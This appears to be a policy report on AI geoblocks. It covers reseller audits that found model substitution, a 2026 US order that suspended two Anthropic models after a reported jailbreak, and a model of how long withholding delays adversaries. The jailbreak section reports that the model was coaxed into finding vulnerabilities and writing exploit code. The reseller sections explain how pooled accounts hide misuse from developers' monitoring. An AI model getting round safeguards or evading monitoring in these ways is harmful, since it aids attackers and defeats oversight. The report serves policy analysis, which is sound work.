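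Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group in March 2023, when developers in China could still use OpenAI's API in practice. Baidu opened it to the general public at the end of August, two weeks after China's own rules took effect. Those rules would have protected Baidu from ChatGPT even if OpenAI had wanted to compete. The Chinese government was also openly encouraging local companies to develop AI, which it considers crucial to its economy and military. The 2024 cut-off probably moved some developers to Chinese models sooner, but China's AI industry already existed by then.

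Many of these substitutes are open-weight models, like Meta's Llama. When a developer switches from OpenAI's API to a downloaded model, OpenAI can no longer monitor their use, and there may be nobody else who does.

### What unofficial resellers really sell

Other users turn to unofficial resellers, which claim to offer the original American models without regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of this market. It identified resellers from researchers' published code, starting with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. Searching for the same web addresses elsewhere brought the total to 17 resellers in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

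From September to December 2025, the auditors tested three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, making 24 combinations. The auditors checked which model was really answering with a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed, and another three gave answers suspiciously far from the official model's. In a trial where the auditors knew the right answer, the program wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services. If that rate holds for the resellers, the 24 checks should produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

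In four of the failures, the customer seems to have received a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. Others were downgrades. At resellers A and E, the product sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. At H, the product sold as GPT-4o mini resembled a small model from Alibaba. Some people who thought they had got around OpenAI's block were apparently using models from Zhipu and Alibaba, which had both advertised for OpenAI's customers in 2024.

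The auditors also gave the official services and the resellers the same tests.

| Test | Model sold | Result at the resellers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 37% correct at all three, against 84% officially |
| Legal reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 to 43 points lower at all three |
| Competition mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 points lower at A |
| Difficult science questions | GPT-5 mini | 1 point higher at E |
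| Harmful requests in disguise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harm score of about 0.67, against 0.90 officially |
| Harmful requests in disguise | GPT-5 mini | Harm score of 0.04 at A, against 0.02 officially |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers but failed badly on medicine and law. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before it answers, which would save money. Price didn't predict quality, so customers can't protect themselves by paying more.

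In the last two rows, a higher score means a more harmful answer. Gemini scored lower at the resellers than at Google, possibly because a model that reasons less gives worse answers to criminals too. GPT-5 mini's score doubled at the resellers, but from a very low level. These results don't show that resellers are generally more dangerous. The main safety problem is unpredictability, since neither the customer nor the model's developer knows which safeguards are working.

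The audit tested only three of the 17 resellers, and people who buy access for other purposes may use different ones. Some customers must also be coming for lower prices or convenience rather than to get around blocks, because the resellers also offer DeepSeek's models, which people in China can use directly.

Users lose privacy because the reseller's server receives every question and answer. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Someone who pastes a medical record or a company's source code into such a service can't know who will read it. Four of the services had closed by the time the study came out.

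The developer loses much of its ability to notice misuse when people go through resellers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. If a thousand people share a reseller's account, their requests arrive mixed together, so Anthropic might notice that someone is planning a cyberattack but be unable to tell who. Banning the account would cut off the other 999 as well. If the reseller has substituted another company's model, the requests never reach Anthropic.

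### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

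*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the US order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide that evening. Its weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Why nationality is harder to enforce than location

If the order had named countries, Anthropic could have started to comply within hours by checking IP addresses. To learn users' nationality, it would have had to collect and check documents from an enormous number of people before letting anyone back in, but the order took effect immediately.

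The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, whom providers can't identify by IP address. A German engineer in Seattle, for example, may share an office connection with American colleagues. Checking passports wouldn't always work either, because US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens even though they hold foreign passports.

Business customers were probably the hardest part, because when a company builds Claude into its own software, Anthropic sees the company's account and not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees could be reaching Fable 5 through internal tools, automated agents or software that selects a model automatically. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". Each business would have had to check its staff and prove the result to Anthropic.

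Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, similarly argues that a global shutdown was the easiest way to comply because customers from many countries share the same cloud system. In Bradford's terms, the service was not divisible by nationality, so a ban on foreigners also cut off the Americans the government had meant to exempt.

### What the government was worried about

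Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Stanciuc linked the order to a jailbreak published on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a different account, in which researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

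Anthropic tested whether this required an unusually capable model. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, then at least for the reported technique, the order kept nothing from foreign attackers that they couldn't get from other models. The government might answer that a jailbreak that works for simple flaws could lead to one that works for serious ones. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

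### How access returned

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The classifier applies to all users, so the order about foreigners also changed the safeguards for Americans.

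Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended cooperation that had begun almost two years earlier, so they did not all result from the order.

The Italian ban on ChatGPT followed a similar course, with a sudden order, a few weeks of negotiation and a return on new terms. But Anthropic was in a weaker position than OpenAI had been in Italy, because OpenAI could have left the Italian market, while most of Anthropic's staff and business are in the US. The US government also made a softer request of OpenAI, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

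Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that banning models over every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The order's speed made it effective. But the Garante had at least published its reasons, and a company can't fix a problem if it doesn't know what the regulator objects to.

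### Europe's wait for Mythos

The order came at a bad time for the EU. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The Commission could not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September.

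The export controls lasted 18 days, so they don't directly explain a delay of more than three months. Their effect may have lasted longer, because Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government before letting more international partners use Mythos 5. The companies' own choices must also have mattered, since OpenAI's handover was much faster.

European pressure may also explain the eventual agreement. Thirty members of the European Parliament had asked for access in May, and the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models took effect in August. The Commission has not said whether either made a difference. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

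### A block lasts until a substitute arrives

A security block is useful only while the people it targets can't get something equally good elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. It covers developers deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights, but the argument about delay also applies to geoblocks.

Suppose that a developer withholds a powerful model. Two groups look for a substitute. One consists of sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals. The other consists of defenders with few resources, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, which Commey writes as λ. The average wait is then 1/λ, and the probability of still being without a substitute after t years is

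**e^(−λt)**

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The λ values are assumed, not measured, and give the following probabilities.

| Time since the model was withheld | Adversaries still without a substitute | Defenders still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
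| 2 years | 15% | 25% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction delays defenders more than the adversaries it was meant to stop. Releasing the model after two years would give new abilities to 15% of adversaries and 25% of defenders.

This doesn't mean release is the better policy. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may have a λ close to zero, so a restriction could hold them back for years. A developer also can't recall weights after publishing them. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and found that each came out best under some assumptions and that the results depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

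The cases above suggest that λ varies widely with the task. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could already find the flaws in the Amazon report, so the wait was zero. For a general-purpose chatbot in Chinese, the wait was about nine months, from the launch of ChatGPT to the public release of Ernie Bot, although Ernie Bot was not necessarily as good. For the full hacking ability of Mythos, the wait could be much longer. A government that wants to justify a block therefore needs to say which ability it is trying to delay, and for whom.

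A block can also speed up the development of substitutes, which shortens the time it is effective. In Commey's model, a group searches harder for a substitute when access is worth more to it. If a block leaves a large market to domestic companies, they too have a stronger reason to build a substitute. In that case, a government that assumes the present gap between American and Chinese models is fixed will overestimate how long a block will remain effective.

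Project Glasswing follows another of the four policies, in which selected defenders get the model before others. This head start helps only if the defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before any public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six months and a defender needs three months on average to put it to use. With Commey's rate for adversaries, a defender who gets the model on the first day has about a 74% chance of being ready in time. If the defender waits three months for access, as ENISA did, the chance falls to about 45%.
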